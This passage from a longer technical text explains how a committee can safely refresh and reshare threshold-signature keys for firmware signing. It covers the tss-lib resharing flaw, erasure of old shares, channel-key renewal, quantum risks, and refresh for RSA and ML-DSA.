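The software library tss-lib erased old shares too early during resharing. Binance created it for threshold signatures with ECDSA, the algorithm Bitcoin uses, and Kudelski Security (2019) audited it. Aumasson and Shlomovits (2021) explain the flaw, which they call "forget and forgive", in *Attacking Threshold Wallets*. Each new member checked the sub-shares it received. If all were valid, it overwrote its old share with the new one. If any was invalid, it stopped and kept the old share. Each member decided alone, so an attacker could send valid sub-shares to some members and invalid ones to others, leaving some with new shares and the rest with old ones.

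In the running example, the refresh from the line 5 + 3X to 5 + X changes the shares from 8, 11 and 14 to 6, 7 and 8. If holder 3 is hostile, it can send a valid value to holder 1 and an invalid one to holder 2. Holder 1 then overwrites 8 with 6, while holder 2 keeps 11. Together they compute 2·6 − 11 = 1 instead of the key, 5. Holder 3 still has both 14 and 8 and can recover the key with either of the others, so it can demand payment for its help.

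One hostile holder can leave the honest holders without a quorum in a single resharing whenever the threshold is a majority. In a 5-of-9 committee, the attacker leaves four honest holders with old shares and four with new ones, and neither group has a quorum. In a 4-of-9 committee, one group would still have a quorum, and the attacker would have to split it again in a later resharing. Aumasson and Shlomovits add that someone outside the committee may be able to carry out the attack by corrupting selected network messages. They list locked funds, extortion and, if the owners have no backup, permanent loss as possible results, but neither they nor the library's developers report an actual victim.

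Shlomovits reported the flaw to the developers, who fixed it in BNB Chain's *github bnb-chain/tss-lib v1.1.0*. They added a final round in which each new member sends an acknowledgement to both committees. Nobody saves anything to disk until they have received acknowledgements from all the other new members. An attacker who sends an invalid sub-share now makes the resharing fail for everyone, but the old shares remain valid.

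The fix works only if everyone receives the same acknowledgements. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) describes four holders, A, B, C and D, who need three shares to sign and are admitting a fifth holder, E. At the end, E sends an acknowledgement to A and B but reports a failure to C and D. A and B discard their old shares, while C and D discard their new ones. Neither pair can sign, but E can supply the third share that A and B need, and so can blackmail the rest.

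The members could have caught E by comparing what they had received. The documentation of AnvoIO's *tss-lib*, a later version of the library, calls this check hash-and-compare. But a lost message can still leave one member believing that the resharing succeeded and another that it failed, and adding another acknowledgement only moves the problem to the new last message. Hess (2023) concludes in *Thesis tss-lib BitForge Remediation* that preventing this completely requires Byzantine consensus, in which honest participants reach the same decision even if others lie.

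Hess also found that a later change had partly undone the fix. While repairing an unrelated flaw in its own version of tss-lib, the company Thesis added a validity check to the final acknowledgement round. A member could then fail that check after others had received everything they needed to finish, and there was no later round to tell them about the failure. Thesis added another round to fix this. Any check that can fail has to come before the committee's final decision, and programmers have to preserve that order in every later patch.

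### A safe order

A committee avoids these failures if nobody erases an old share until the holders have confirmed together that the new shares work. The table assumes a 5-of-9 committee.

| Step | What the holders do | If the process stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deal | Send one another contributions or sub-shares | The old shares still work. The holders erase what they received and start again. |
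| 2. Verify | Check each value against the commitments and settle accusations | The old shares still work. The holders exclude any cheat and start again. |
| 3. Agree | Sign one list of contributors and one set of new commitments | The old shares still work. The holders keep the values they received, since a different list may need them. |
| 4. Confirm | State that their new shares match the commitments | Some holders have two valid shares. The committee continues to sign with the old ones. |
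| 5. Test-sign | Sign with the new shares and check against the fused key | If the test failed, the holders discard the new shares and keep the old ones. |
| 6. Activate | Switch to the new shares for all signing | Some holders may use old shares and others new ones. Mixed signatures fail, but nothing is lost. |
| 7. Delete | Erase the old shares and everything that could rebuild them | The new shares work. The old set remains usable until five holders have erased theirs. |

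The test signature in step 5 should come from exactly five holders, because a test with all nine can succeed even if somebody has secretly raised the threshold. In the earlier example of this fraud, three holders had the shares 7, 11 and 0, and any two should have been enough. All three get 3·7 − 3·11 + 0 = −12, which is the correct key, 5, modulo 17, but holders 1 and 2 alone get 2·7 − 11 = 3. Trail of Bits warned that the same fraud could make an existing key unrecoverable in most resharing schemes based on Feldman's checks, though it found no resharing program with the flaw.

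A successful test shows only that the five shares used in it work together. The other four holders can check their shares against the public commitments. If the committee refreshes whenever it meets to sign a release, signing the release can serve as the test. The holders sign it with their new shares, load it on a spare chip, and erase the old shares after the chip accepts it.

Software can erase old shares automatically before the new ones have been tested. In sample code on pkg.go.dev for another version of tss-lib, the library wipes an old member's key data when it signals that resharing has finished. To keep that data until after a test signature, an application would have to make its own copy.

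### How many confirmations are enough

The activation rule in *Pivot* covers steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 but does not use a test signature. A leader, rotated each period, sends a PROPOSE message with a certificate that lists the public key, the new commitments, the period number, the contributors and a hash of any complaints. Each holder compares the certificate with its own calculations and, if they match, broadcasts a signed PREPARE message. After receiving t PREPARE messages for the same certificate, a holder broadcasts COMMIT. After receiving t COMMIT messages, it activates its new share and then erases the old one. Until activation, it answers every request with the old share. Each request includes its period number, so no holder contributes a share from the wrong set.

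In a 5-of-9 committee, this means five COMMIT messages, and four of them could come from hostile holders. If the hostile four sent their messages only to holder 1, that holder could activate and erase alone. The other four honest holders would still have old shares, so the five could not sign without the attackers. *Pivot* rules this out by assuming a broadcast channel that gives every honest holder the same messages. Its security proof covers only attackers who read what they can but follow the protocol, so a committee whose members might break the protocol needs a stricter rule.

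If up to f holders may be hostile and signing takes t shares, the committee needs t + f confirmations before anyone erases an old share, because up to f confirmations may be false and t honest holders must have working new shares. A 5-of-9 committee therefore needs seven confirmations if two holders may be hostile, and all nine if four may be. When all nine are required, one holder can delay the erasure indefinitely by refusing to confirm. The committee can still sign in the meantime, so the delay is much less harmful than losing the key.

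Counting the confirmations helps only if everyone sees the same count. Nine people in one room can sign a single sheet listing the commitments, and erase their old shares only after everyone has seen the completed sheet. Remote holders need a consensus protocol or a public record that nobody can make look different to different readers.

### When messages have no deadline

On an asynchronous network, the committee can't wait for all nine confirmations, because a hostile holder may never send one and the others can't tell whether it is silent or just slow. If up to f of the n holders may be faulty, the others can safely wait for only n − f messages. The missing messages may all be from slow but honest holders, so up to f of those received may be false. This guarantees only n − 2f honest confirmations, and that number must be at least t. Since t must be greater than f to keep the key secret,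 n must be at least 3f + 1, which is why asynchronous protocols usually tolerate fewer than a third of the holders being faulty.

*APSS* (Zhou, Schneider and van Renesse, 2005) presents a refresh protocol for asynchronous networks that doesn't need the holders to agree on a single new set of shares. It splits the key into numbers that add up to it. For a 2-of-4 committee with the key 5, the four numbers could be 1, 2, 9 and 10, whose sum is 22, or 5 modulo 17. Holder 1 gets every number except the first, holder 2 every number except the second, and so on. Each holder therefore lacks one number, but any two holders have all four between them. In a refresh, the holders split each number into four random pieces. They add the first pieces together to get the first new number, the second pieces to get the second, and so on, so the total stays the same.

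Three holders have a copy of each number, so one slow holder doesn't stop the refresh. A coordinator picks whose pieces to use for each number. Because the coordinator may also be slow or hostile, several holders coordinate at once, and each may produce a different set of new shares. Choosing among the sets would require consensus, and Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no protocol without random choices can guarantee consensus on an asynchronous network if even one participant may crash. APSS instead lets several labelled sets coexist. Having several sets doesn't make theft easier, because the sets are independent and a thief still needs a quorum's shares from a single set.

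APSS has no common clock, so a period can't begin at a set time. A set of shares is at risk from the start of the refresh that creates it until the end of the refresh that replaces it. An attacker who delays messages can keep the old shares in existence for longer, and the limit on compromises must hold for that whole time. The delay can't trick the committee into treating a slow holder as a failed one.

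The main disadvantage of APSS is the number of pieces it needs. Nine holders, of whom two may be faulty, need 36, which is manageable. Twenty-two holders, of whom seven may be faulty, need 170,544, and each piece splits into another 170,544 at every refresh. The newer asynchronous protocols avoid this growth by voting on one set of contributions. A firmware committee can still use APSS's labels, so that its members know which shares belong together if a refresh stops halfway.

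### Holders who miss a refresh

Holders who keep their shares in safes will sometimes miss a refresh. Nobody else can erase their old shares, so if two of nine holders are absent, their two old shares remain. A thief who copied three other shares before the refresh then needs only those two to get the key.

*Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, by Kondi, Magri and colleagues, studies refreshes in which some devices take part and the others catch up later, even if most of the participating devices are hostile. It defines a requirement called unanimous erasure, meaning that honest devices must reach the same decision about whether to erase their old shares. It also presents a practical protocol for wallets with a threshold of two.

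A returning holder can catch up by collecting the encrypted values that the others saved, decrypting them, and adding them to the old share, as in Chen and Lindell's protocol. A thief who copied both the old share and the holder's decryption key can do the same. Five holders with current shares can instead compute the missing share with the restoration method from the 1995 protocol and send the results to a machine with a new decryption key. This takes one run, however many refreshes the holder missed. For a small committee that meets in person, restoration seems the better choice.

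The committee also has to limit how many holders can be absent. If three of nine miss a refresh and the others discard the messages meant for those three, only six current shares exist. Losing two of the six would leave four, which is too few to sign, and the absent holders' old shares could not be combined with the new ones. Requiring at least seven holders to confirm their new shares before anyone erases an old one would prevent this. The committee should then restore the absent holders' shares before the next refresh.

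### Backups

A backup of the whole key would protect against losing it in a failed refresh, but anyone who stole the backup could sign alone, even after later refreshes. The committee would again face the 33% risk of a single holder.

Holders can instead back up their own shares. Suppose each copy of a share, including a backup, has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss each quarter, all independent. Suppose also that holders replace lost copies at each refresh if they can. The table gives the chances over ten years.

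| Committee | Loss without backups | Theft without backups | Loss with backups | Theft with backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 in 10 million | 5 in 10 million | Almost none | 15 in a million |
| 7-of-9 | 0.3% | 1 in 70 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 2 in 1 billion |
| 5-of-5 | 87% | 4 in 1 billion | 2% | 1 in 10 million |

For a 5-of-9 committee, backups raise the combined risk from about 1 in a million to 15 in a million, because they help only if five holders lose their shares in the same quarter. Backups help a 7-of-9 committee, where three losses end signing, and a 5-of-5 committee badly needs them. States that want a high threshold so that each has a veto should therefore plan for backups from the start.

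Loss and theft of the key also have different consequences if the firmware limits what a chip's owner can do. A thief with the key can remove the limits. If the key is lost, the limits stay in place, but nobody can sign fixes for flaws that owners may find later. A government that relies on the limits would probably accept more risk of loss to reduce the risk of theft. A manufacturer that has to fix customers' chips might prefer the opposite.

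Extra holders are often better than backups. An 11-member committee with the threshold still at five has a theft risk of about 2 in a million and a loss risk of about 1 in 8 billion. The additional shares also take part in every refresh, whereas a holder has to remember to replace a backup. If a software fault produces a wrong share, automatic backups may copy it over the last good one. The safe order protects against this by keeping the old share until the new ones have passed the test.

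Holders must delete every backup of an old share along with the original. *Pivot* requires them to erase everything from which an old share could be rebuilt, including the random numbers and messages from the refresh. If five holders each leave last quarter's backup in a safe, those backups can still be used together to sign, even if all nine holders have wiped their machines.

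## Erasing old shares and protecting the messages that carry new ones

After a refresh or handover, any t old shares from the same period can still reconstruct the key for as long as copies exist. The new shares protect the key only if enough holders erase their old ones and nobody can work out the new shares from the messages that created them.

### What old shares can still do

In the running example, holders 1 and 2 had the shares 8 and 11 before the refresh and 6 and 7 after it. Anyone who finds copies of both old shares can still compute the key, because 2·8 − 11 = 5.

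Anyone holding the old pair of shares can also sign without computing the key. In the earlier signing example, those shares gave the partial results 2 and 4 and the signature (76, 6). With the new shares and the same random numbers, the partial results would be 11 and 12. These add up to 23, or 6 modulo 17, so the signature is again (76, 6).

A chip therefore can't distinguish a former quorum's signature from the current quorum's. A version number in the firmware doesn't help, since the former quorum can sign a file with any version number. The owner of an ordinary service could switch to a new public key, but the chip's verification key is fused, so a former quorum's signatures stay valid for the life of the chip.

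### How many holders must erase

Desmedt and Jajodia showed that once n−t+1 holders have erased their old shares, too few old shares remain to form a quorum, so the other holders can keep theirs without harm.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of failing to erase a share properly in any quarter, independently of the others. The table shows the probability that at least one quarter in ten years leaves a quorum of old shares unerased.

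| Committee | Holders who must erase | Chance of a leftover quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 7 | 89% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 3.5% |
| 7-of-9 | 3 | 0.01% |
| 9-of-9 | 1 | 4 in 100 million |

In practice, failures to erase old shares may not be independent. A holder whose backup program keeps everything fails to erase its old share every quarter, and five such holders in a 5-of-9 committee leave a usable quorum of shares for every past period.

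Enough holders must erase their old shares before a thief copies them. If a thief has already copied two shares from a 5-of-9 committee, two of the other seven holders can keep theirs, but five must erase theirs. If the thief has copied four, all five remaining holders must erase theirs.

This count also limits how much the members need to trust one another. In a 5-of-9 committee, a state that erases its own share needs only four others to do the same, whatever the four it trusts least do with theirs. In a 7-of-9 committee, it needs only two others.

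### Why ordinary computers need erasure

Suppose the holders never erase their old shares. In the first period, a thief breaks into holder 1's machine and copies its share, 8. In the second period, the thief breaks into holder 2's machine and finds the old share, 11, next to the current one, 7. The thief can now compute the key from 8 and 11, even though a 2-of-3 committee should withstand the compromise of one holder per period.

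No refresh protocol can protect the key from a thief who breaks into enough machines if those machines never erase anything. Whatever the holders store, any t of them must be able to use the key in the first period. A thief who breaks into t machines over two or more periods can recover what each contained in the first period, then use the key by running the holders' computation on the copies. Encrypting the old shares doesn't help, because a machine that erases nothing also keeps the decryption key. Falk and colleagues therefore treat secure deletion as a basic requirement of any refresh protocol.

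### A quantum exception

The argument assumes that a thief can copy whatever a machine has ever stored. But nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one usually changes it irreversibly. *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* (Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues, 2026) uses these properties to refresh shares securely without erasure. The share holders need quantum computers but exchange only ordinary messages, so they don't need a quantum network.

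The protocol relies on one-shot signatures and witness encryption. The signing key for a one-shot signature is a quantum state that can sign only one message. Witness encryption locks a message so that only someone with the solution to a stated problem can open it. Together they could make an old share unusable, as erasing it would. For example, suppose opening a share requires a one-shot signature on the word "open". A holder who instead uses the signing key to sign "next period" can then never open that share, even with a complete record of everything else. With a stronger form of witness encryption, Cojocaru and colleagues also show how the holders could use the secret without reconstructing it, as signing would require.

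One-shot signatures are far from practical. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) reduced the signing key from the order of λ⁴ qubits to λ², where breaking the scheme takes an attacker about 2^λ steps. For λ = 128, ignoring constant factors, that is a reduction from about 270 million qubits to 16,000. Outside an idealised model, the proof assumes quantum-resistant program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

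Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, designed the circuits and counted the qubits and gates they need. With a security parameter of only 10, generating a key takes 2,438 error-corrected qubits and about 678 million gates, and signing a single bit can take another 761 million gates. These figures exclude the obfuscation, which the scheme needs for security but which Muraleedharan and colleagues consider largely impractical. A trusted party also has to set up the public programs, since anyone who knows the secret inside them can recreate used signing keys. Each holder would also have to keep a fragile quantum state intact from one refresh to the next, perhaps for three months.

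Witness encryption has advanced further. Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*, built the first practical scheme that works for general problems. A locked message takes 7.88 GiB, down from more than 100 billion GiB in the construction they started from, and a laptop can lock or open one in seconds. But the scheme uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break, and every holder in Cojocaru and colleagues' protocol has a quantum computer. Tse and colleagues note that the quantum-resistant alternatives rest on assumptions devised specifically for them, some of which have known counterexamples.

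### Erasing a share in practice

To erase a share, a holder has to delete every copy of it and any data that could be used to rebuild it. Holder 1 changed its share from 8 to 6 by adding a total of 15, so anyone who finds the 6 and the 15 can recover the 8.

Copies of an old share are easy to overlook. Deleting a file usually removes only its directory entry. Overwriting the file may not be enough, because solid-state drives write new data to a different place and can leave the old contents behind. Operating systems copy memory to disk when memory runs short, when the machine hibernates and sometimes when it crashes. Virtual machines save snapshots, and logs may contain the messages from a refresh. Even wiping the share from memory can fail, because the compiler may remove an instruction that overwrites data the program never reads again.

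Encryption reduces what a holder must erase to a single key. The holder can encrypt each period's share under a new random key, keep that key on one small device, and destroy the device or the key when the period ends. This makes every encrypted copy of the share useless, including copies in forgotten backups. The share is still readable in memory while the machine signs or refreshes, so the machine should never write its memory to disk and should stay off at other times.

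A hardware security module can keep the share from ever leaving in readable form, but only if it runs the threshold protocol itself. A module that sends the share to a computer for each refresh exposes it to all the problems above. Many modules can also make encrypted backups for another module of the same brand. A holder could restore such a backup after a refresh and recover the old share, so the committee should disable these backups or require modules that reject outdated ones.

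### Convincing a distrustful partner

A holder who secretly keeps a copy of a share can send exactly the same messages as one who erases it, so no exchange of messages between ordinary computers can prove that the share is gone. A partner can only look for evidence about where the share has been and who could have copied it.

| Method | What it can show | What the partner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
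| Signed promise | The holder said it erased the share | The holder |
| Hardware security module | The share could not leave in readable form | The module's maker and its settings |
| Witnessed destruction | One particular device no longer exists | That nobody copied the share earlier |
| Attestation | A device with known software reported the erasure | The device's maker, the software and the device's resistance to tampering |

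Witnessed destruction is the easiest method for diplomats to understand. The holders meet, confirm that their new shares work, and grind up the old devices in front of everyone. This is stronger evidence that no copy of an old share survives if the witnesses have also controlled the devices from the start. For example, each device could decrypt its new share internally at one meeting and stay in a bag with several states' seals until the next. Without such controls, a holder could have copied the share before the device was destroyed.

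In attestation, a device uses a key from its manufacturer to sign a report that contains a hash of its software. The partner compares this hash with the hash of a program its own experts have reviewed, to learn what the device does with the share. The program must never export the share, and it must store the new share on the same device where it erases the old one. Otherwise a holder could receive the new share on a second device and keep the old share on the first. The senders must also encrypt the new values to a key that only the reviewed program can use.

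A government that keeps a device in its own building for years can try to open it or extract the maker's key. It might also have influence over the maker. The committee can limit this danger by using several makers, because it needs only n−t+1 genuine erasures. If a 5-of-9 committee buys three devices from each of three makers, one dishonest maker can fake at most three erasures, which leaves six when the committee needs five.

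### What recorded messages reveal

Holders can't erase copies that an eavesdropper has made. During a refresh or handover, they send one another encrypted values, which anyone who can tap the network can record. In the 1995 protocol, the holders broadcast these values to everyone.

Suppose a thief stole holder 1's old share, 8, before the refresh, recorded all the encrypted messages, and breaks the encryption years later. The messages to holder 1 contain the values 9 and 2, from holders 2 and 3. Holder 1 never sent its own value, 4, but the thief can work it out from the 8 that holder 1 sent to holder 2. The only line that is 0 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 2 is 4X, which is 4 at X = 1. The thief adds 4, 9 and 2 to the stolen share and gets 23, which is 6 modulo 17, holder 1's new share.

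A thief who can read the messages from every refresh can update any stolen share this way. The thief can also subtract instead of add, turning a current share back into an old one that the holder erased. Shares stolen in different periods can then be combined, so the 5-of-9 committee's risk over ten years returns to 14%, the same as if it had never refreshed.

A thief who can't break the encryption has to steal decryption keys. To update one share in a 5-of-9 committee, the thief needs that holder's key and the keys of four others. The four other keys reveal four values of the holder's own polynomial, which are enough to determine it when combined with its known zero. If the holders use the same channel keys for years, the thief can collect all five one at a time.

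Recording a handover is more dangerous than recording a refresh, because handover messages contain pieces of the new shares. In the handover to a 3-of-5 committee, new holder 1 received 12 and 5, which the public weights, 10 and 8, turn into its share, 7. A thief who decrypts the messages to three new holders can therefore compute their shares and then the key. The messages of the 1995 refresh reveal nothing about the key, even if someone decrypts them all, because every contribution is zero at X = 0.

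A committee whose members haven't changed should therefore refresh by adding such polynomials instead of resharing the key to itself. When its members change, they could exchange the sub-shares in person.

### Renewing the channel keys

Long-term channel keys defeat the purpose of a refresh. An intruder who copies a holder's decryption key can read all later messages to that holder, including those that carry new shares, even after losing access to the machine. An intruder who copies the holder's message-signing key can also impersonate the holder.

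Herzberg and colleagues therefore start every update by replacing these keys. Each holder generates a new key pair and broadcasts the public key, signed with its previous private key. An intruder who has left the machine doesn't learn the new private key. To protect recorded messages too, the holders have to erase their old decryption keys. Falk and colleagues have them do this at the end of each refresh.

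An intruder who copied a holder's previous private key can still sign a false announcement of a new key in that holder's name. The real holder also announces its new key, so the others receive two different keys with valid signatures. They can then tell that the holder has been compromised, but not which key is genuine. The administrators reboot the holder's machine, which generates another pair of keys, and install its new public key on all the other machines.

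This remedy assumes that an attacker can't block an honest holder's announcement. On a real network, an attacker might block it and send only the false one, and the others would accept the attacker's key. And once an intruder has copied all of a holder's secrets, the holder can no longer prove its identity over the network, so someone has to deliver its new public key by another route. In a company, an administrator can do this, but governments would probably have to exchange keys in person or through their embassies.

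Falk and colleagues propose giving each holder a small signing device, such as a YubiKey or the secure chip in a phone, whose private key nobody can extract. The other holders store the device's public key in read-only memory. An intruder who controls the holder's machine can use the device, but only until the holder reboots.

The intruder could have the device sign a false channel key before the reboot, then present it afterward. To prevent this, each of the other holders sends a fresh random number at the start of the refresh. The rebooted holder generates new channel keys and has the device sign the new public key together with that number. A signature from an earlier period fails the check because the intruder could not have predicted the number.

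If everyone trusts a common source of random numbers, the whole committee needs only one number per refresh. Nine people in a room could produce it by rolling dice. The method still depends on the device's maker and doesn't help if a thief takes the device.

### Quantum computers and the channels

Renewing the keys doesn't help if the encryption itself fails, and a large enough quantum computer would break the methods that most networks still use to set up encrypted channels. No such machine is publicly known, but myITforum's *Why Post-Quantum Can’t Wait* (2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. On 2 December 2026 the agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. New purchases face a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'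 *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

How much this matters to a committee depends on its signature algorithm. A quantum computer could derive a Schnorr or RSA signing key directly from the public key, so recorded messages would add little. If the signature algorithm is quantum-resistant, the public key alone would reveal nothing useful, and the channels can become the weakest point. Someone who recorded a handover over ordinary channels would get the signing key once they had a quantum computer.

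A manufacturer that fuses a quantum-resistant verification key into its chips needs quantum-resistant channels from the day the holders first receive shares, because upgrading the channels later doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already stored. The encryption has to last as long as the chips. Making the messages' signatures quantum-resistant is less urgent, because a forger has to act while the refresh is under way.

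A small committee can avoid recordings by meeting in person. Nine holders could hand one another the private values on memory cards and destroy the cards before they leave.

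## Which signature algorithms allow refresh and resharing

Refresh and resharing are simple in the running example because the key is a number modulo 17, and 17 is public. The holders can add random shares of zero, reduce the results modulo 17 and still combine them with public weights. Some signature algorithms have keys of this kind. In others, the modulus is secret, the shares must be small or there is no useful arithmetic. Several of these other algorithms are used to sign firmware.

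### Keys modulo a known prime

A Schnorr key is a number modulo a public prime, usually of about 256 bits, so every protocol described so far works on it directly. They also work on keys for EdDSA, a standardised variant of Schnorr signatures. An EdDSA signer normally stores a random seed and hashes it to get the number used for signing. The holders have to share that number rather than the seed, because hashing shares of the seed doesn't give shares of the number.

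BLS signatures are easier still. The signer hashes the message and raises the hash to the power of the key. If a message hashes to 9 in the running example, the signature with the key 5 is 9⁵, or 30 modulo 103. Holders 1 and 2, with the refreshed shares 6 and 7, compute 9⁶ = 64 and 9⁷ = 61. Anyone can combine these with the weights 2 and −1 to get the same signature, 64²/61 = 30. Cimatti and colleagues note that holders can sign in a single round of messages and that the most common threshold version lets them renew their shares periodically. The holders prepare no random numbers beforehand, so they only have to renew their shares.

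An ECDSA key is also a number modulo a known prime, so holders can refresh and reshare it in the usual way. Signing is harder because an ECDSA signature contains u·(h + r·s), where s is the key, h is the hash of the message, r is public and u is a random secret. The holders must therefore multiply two shared secrets, u and s. If each holder multiplies its two shares, the products lie on a polynomial of degree 2t−2, and recovering the result takes 2t−1 holders. In a 5-of-9 committee, all nine would have to sign.

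Many newer protocols avoid this by multiplying under encryption, using an auxiliary key for each holder. The holders often also prepare shares of u and u·s before they know the message. A thief can use either the auxiliary keys or the prepared shares to get the signing key despite a refresh. If u is 3 and u·s is 15, a thief who collects enough shares of both can divide 15 by 3 to get the key, however often the holders have refreshed the shares of the key itself. In protocols that send the pieces of u encrypted under the auxiliary keys, a thief can record one signing session and steal the signers' auxiliary keys one at a time over several years. The thief can then decrypt the pieces of u and combine u with the published signature to get the key. At every refresh, the holders should therefore delete unused prepared shares and generate new auxiliary keys.

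### RSA and its secret modulus

An RSA public key contains an exponent e and a number N, the product of two secret primes P and Q. The signature on M is Mᵈ modulo N, where d is the private exponent. Exponents can be reduced modulo λ, the least common multiple of P−1 and Q−1, so λ takes the place of the 17. But λ has to stay secret, because anyone who knows it can compute d from e.

For example, if P = 5 and Q = 11, then N = 55 and λ = 20. If e = 3, then d = 7, since 3·7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 20. Holders who don't know λ can't reduce their shares modulo λ. They can't use Shamir weights such as 3/2 either, because λ is always even and dividing by 2 is impossible modulo an even number.

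Frankel, Gemmell and colleagues published the first refresh protocol for RSA in *Proactive RSA* (1997). They intended it for long-lived keys that are hard to replace and whose holders would change as companies merged and governments changed. The holders keep integers that add up to d, such as 50 and −43. To sign M = 2, they compute 2⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁴³ modulo 55 and multiply the results, which gives 2⁷ = 128, or 18 modulo 55. The signature is valid because 18³ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 55.

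Earlier refresh techniques would make the shares grow. Without a modulus to reduce by, the holders can hide a share only by adding a random number much larger than the share itself. The next refresh then needs an even larger random number. With a margin of 128 bits each time, forty quarterly refreshes would add 5,120 bits to every share, which is more than the length of a typical RSA key.

Frankel and colleagues instead have each holder split its share into new pieces, choosing all but one at random from a fixed range. Holder 1 could split 50 into 12 and 38, and holder 2 could split −43 into 20 and −63. The new shares are 12 + 20 = 32 and 38 − 63 = −25, which still add up to 7. The first new share is the sum of two random numbers from the fixed range, and the second is whatever brings the total to 7. The size of the old shares affects neither, so the shares stay small after any number of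 refreshes. The protocol also publishes a number g raised to each share modulo N, so others can check the shares much as they would with Feldman's commitments.

With only two numbers, both holders must be present. A small committee can get a t-of-n threshold as APSS does, by giving a different number to each possible group of n−t+1 holders. A 5-of-9 committee needs 126 numbers, and each holder keeps 70 of them. At a refresh, each number is split into 126 pieces. Together, the pieces total several megabytes for a 3,072-bit key. A committee could therefore refresh the key of an RSA-based chip such as a Jetson module, but it would need software written for this purpose.

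### ML-DSA with shares over the full field

ML-DSA is a signature algorithm that NIST standardised to withstand quantum computers. Its key consists of small whole numbers, and in ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, it has 3,840 of them, each between −2 and 2. To sign, the signer computes z = y + c·s, where s is part of the key, y is a random mask and c comes from hashing the message with a value derived from the mask. The signer publishes z only if it passes several checks, mainly on its size, and otherwise starts again with a new mask. Without these checks, the signatures would gradually reveal the key.

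All this arithmetic is modulo 8,380,417, a public prime, so the holders can share each small number over the whole field with Shamir's method. With 17 as the prime instead, −1 becomes 16. On the line 16 + 6X, its shares at X = 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 11 and 0. A refresh that adds 4X changes them to 9, 2 and 12, and the first two still give 2·9 − 2 = 16. The shares can be large even though the number they hide is small. One holder's share of a whole ML-DSA-87 key takes about 11 KB, and an ordinary refresh of a 5-of-9 committee transfers about 0.8 MB.

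Kao (2026), in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, built a signing protocol on shares of this kind. The holders' partial results are large, but their weighted sum is an ordinary small z that any standard verifier accepts. Kao tested committees from 2-of-3 to 32-of-45 with ML-DSA-65, the middle version. A 3-of-5 signature took about 22 milliseconds without trusted hardware. The protocol needs a trusted dealer to create the shares because it is difficult for holders to prove that a jointly generated key is small. A refresh avoids this problem because it doesn't change the key. Kao only sketches a refresh, using the usual method of adding shares of zero.

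Kao also warns that signing may fail if the holders refresh their key shares after preparing a mask but before using it. The sum should still be right if every signer uses a key share from the same period, because the mask and the key have separate polynomials. The holders should still delete unused masks at each refresh, because a thief who collects a quorum's shares of one mask can subtract the mask from the published z and compute the key.

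Checking the contributions to a refresh is harder than with Schnorr keys. If a holder published g raised to a number modulo 8,380,417, anyone could find the number by trying about eight million exponents. An early version of *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026), another protocol with full-field shares, instead published each share multiplied by a public matrix. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that anyone could undo the multiplication by solving simultaneous equations, and so recover every key share from the public messages. GoSSamer's checks, which use hashes and random weights, might be adapted to this task. Without such checks, a committee can detect a bad contribution only through the test signature, which doesn't identify who sent it.

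### A limit on the number of signatures

A single ML-DSA signer picks each possible mask value with equal probability. In Kao's protocol and in TALUS, the mask is a sum of random numbers from several holders, and such sums cluster around the middle, like the total of two dice. The published z values then cluster around c·s, and someone who analyses enough signatures can work out s. Kao and Chang prove that this attack recovers the key after about a billion signatures from any protocol that produces standard ML-DSA signatures with a mask of this kind.

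TALUS sets a much lower limit of about 16,000 signatures, because it also replaces a check that protects another part of the key. After that, it requires a new public key. A refresh doesn't reset the count, since the signatures reveal information about the key itself, not the shares. A committee that signs four releases a year would never reach the limit, but a manufacturer that signs a hundred builds a day would reach it in less than six months and couldn't replace a fused key.

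A month after Niot's attack, *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) showed how to break a later version of TALUS. A hostile coordinator and t−1 hostile holders use the same mask with two quorums. Each honest holder uses its share of the mask only once, but subtracting one z from the other cancels the mask and reveals the key. The current version ties each mask to one quorum. It is too early to trust this protocol with a key that nobody can replace.

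Quorus, a protocol by Alexander Bienstock and others, avoids the leak because its holders jointly generate a mask that is as evenly distributed as a single signer's. It requires an honest majority and many rounds of messages. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, reports an average of between 23 and 79 rounds per signature. That many rounds is a serious drawback for a web server but hardly matters to a committee that signs once a quarter.

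### ML-DSA with small shares

*Mithril* (Celi, Delerue and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that needs only about four rounds per signature and protects the key even if t−1 holders are hostile. Each holder checks the size of its own partial result before publishing it, so its part of the key has to be small. The key is a sum of small numbers, one for every group of n−t+1 holders, as in the RSA arrangement above. The number of groups grows with the committee, which limits the committee's size. *Mithril* considers about eight holders practical. *Pebble* (Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sharing with a different type of mask, which simplifies the security proof.

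An ordinary refresh would make these protocols useless because the new parts of the key would be too large. Suppose one of the key's numbers is 1, split into 1, 1 and −1. Adding 9, 3 and 5, which total 0 modulo 17, gives 10, 4 and 4. These still add up to 1 modulo 17, but they are no longer small. In ML-DSA-87, uniformly random additions would produce parts of up to about four million, while a valid signature allows values of only up to about half a million, so almost every signing attempt would fail.

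Adding small random numbers to the shares instead would let the holders keep signing for a while, but the shares would grow with each refresh. Each new share would also be close to the old one, so a thief could still use old shares.

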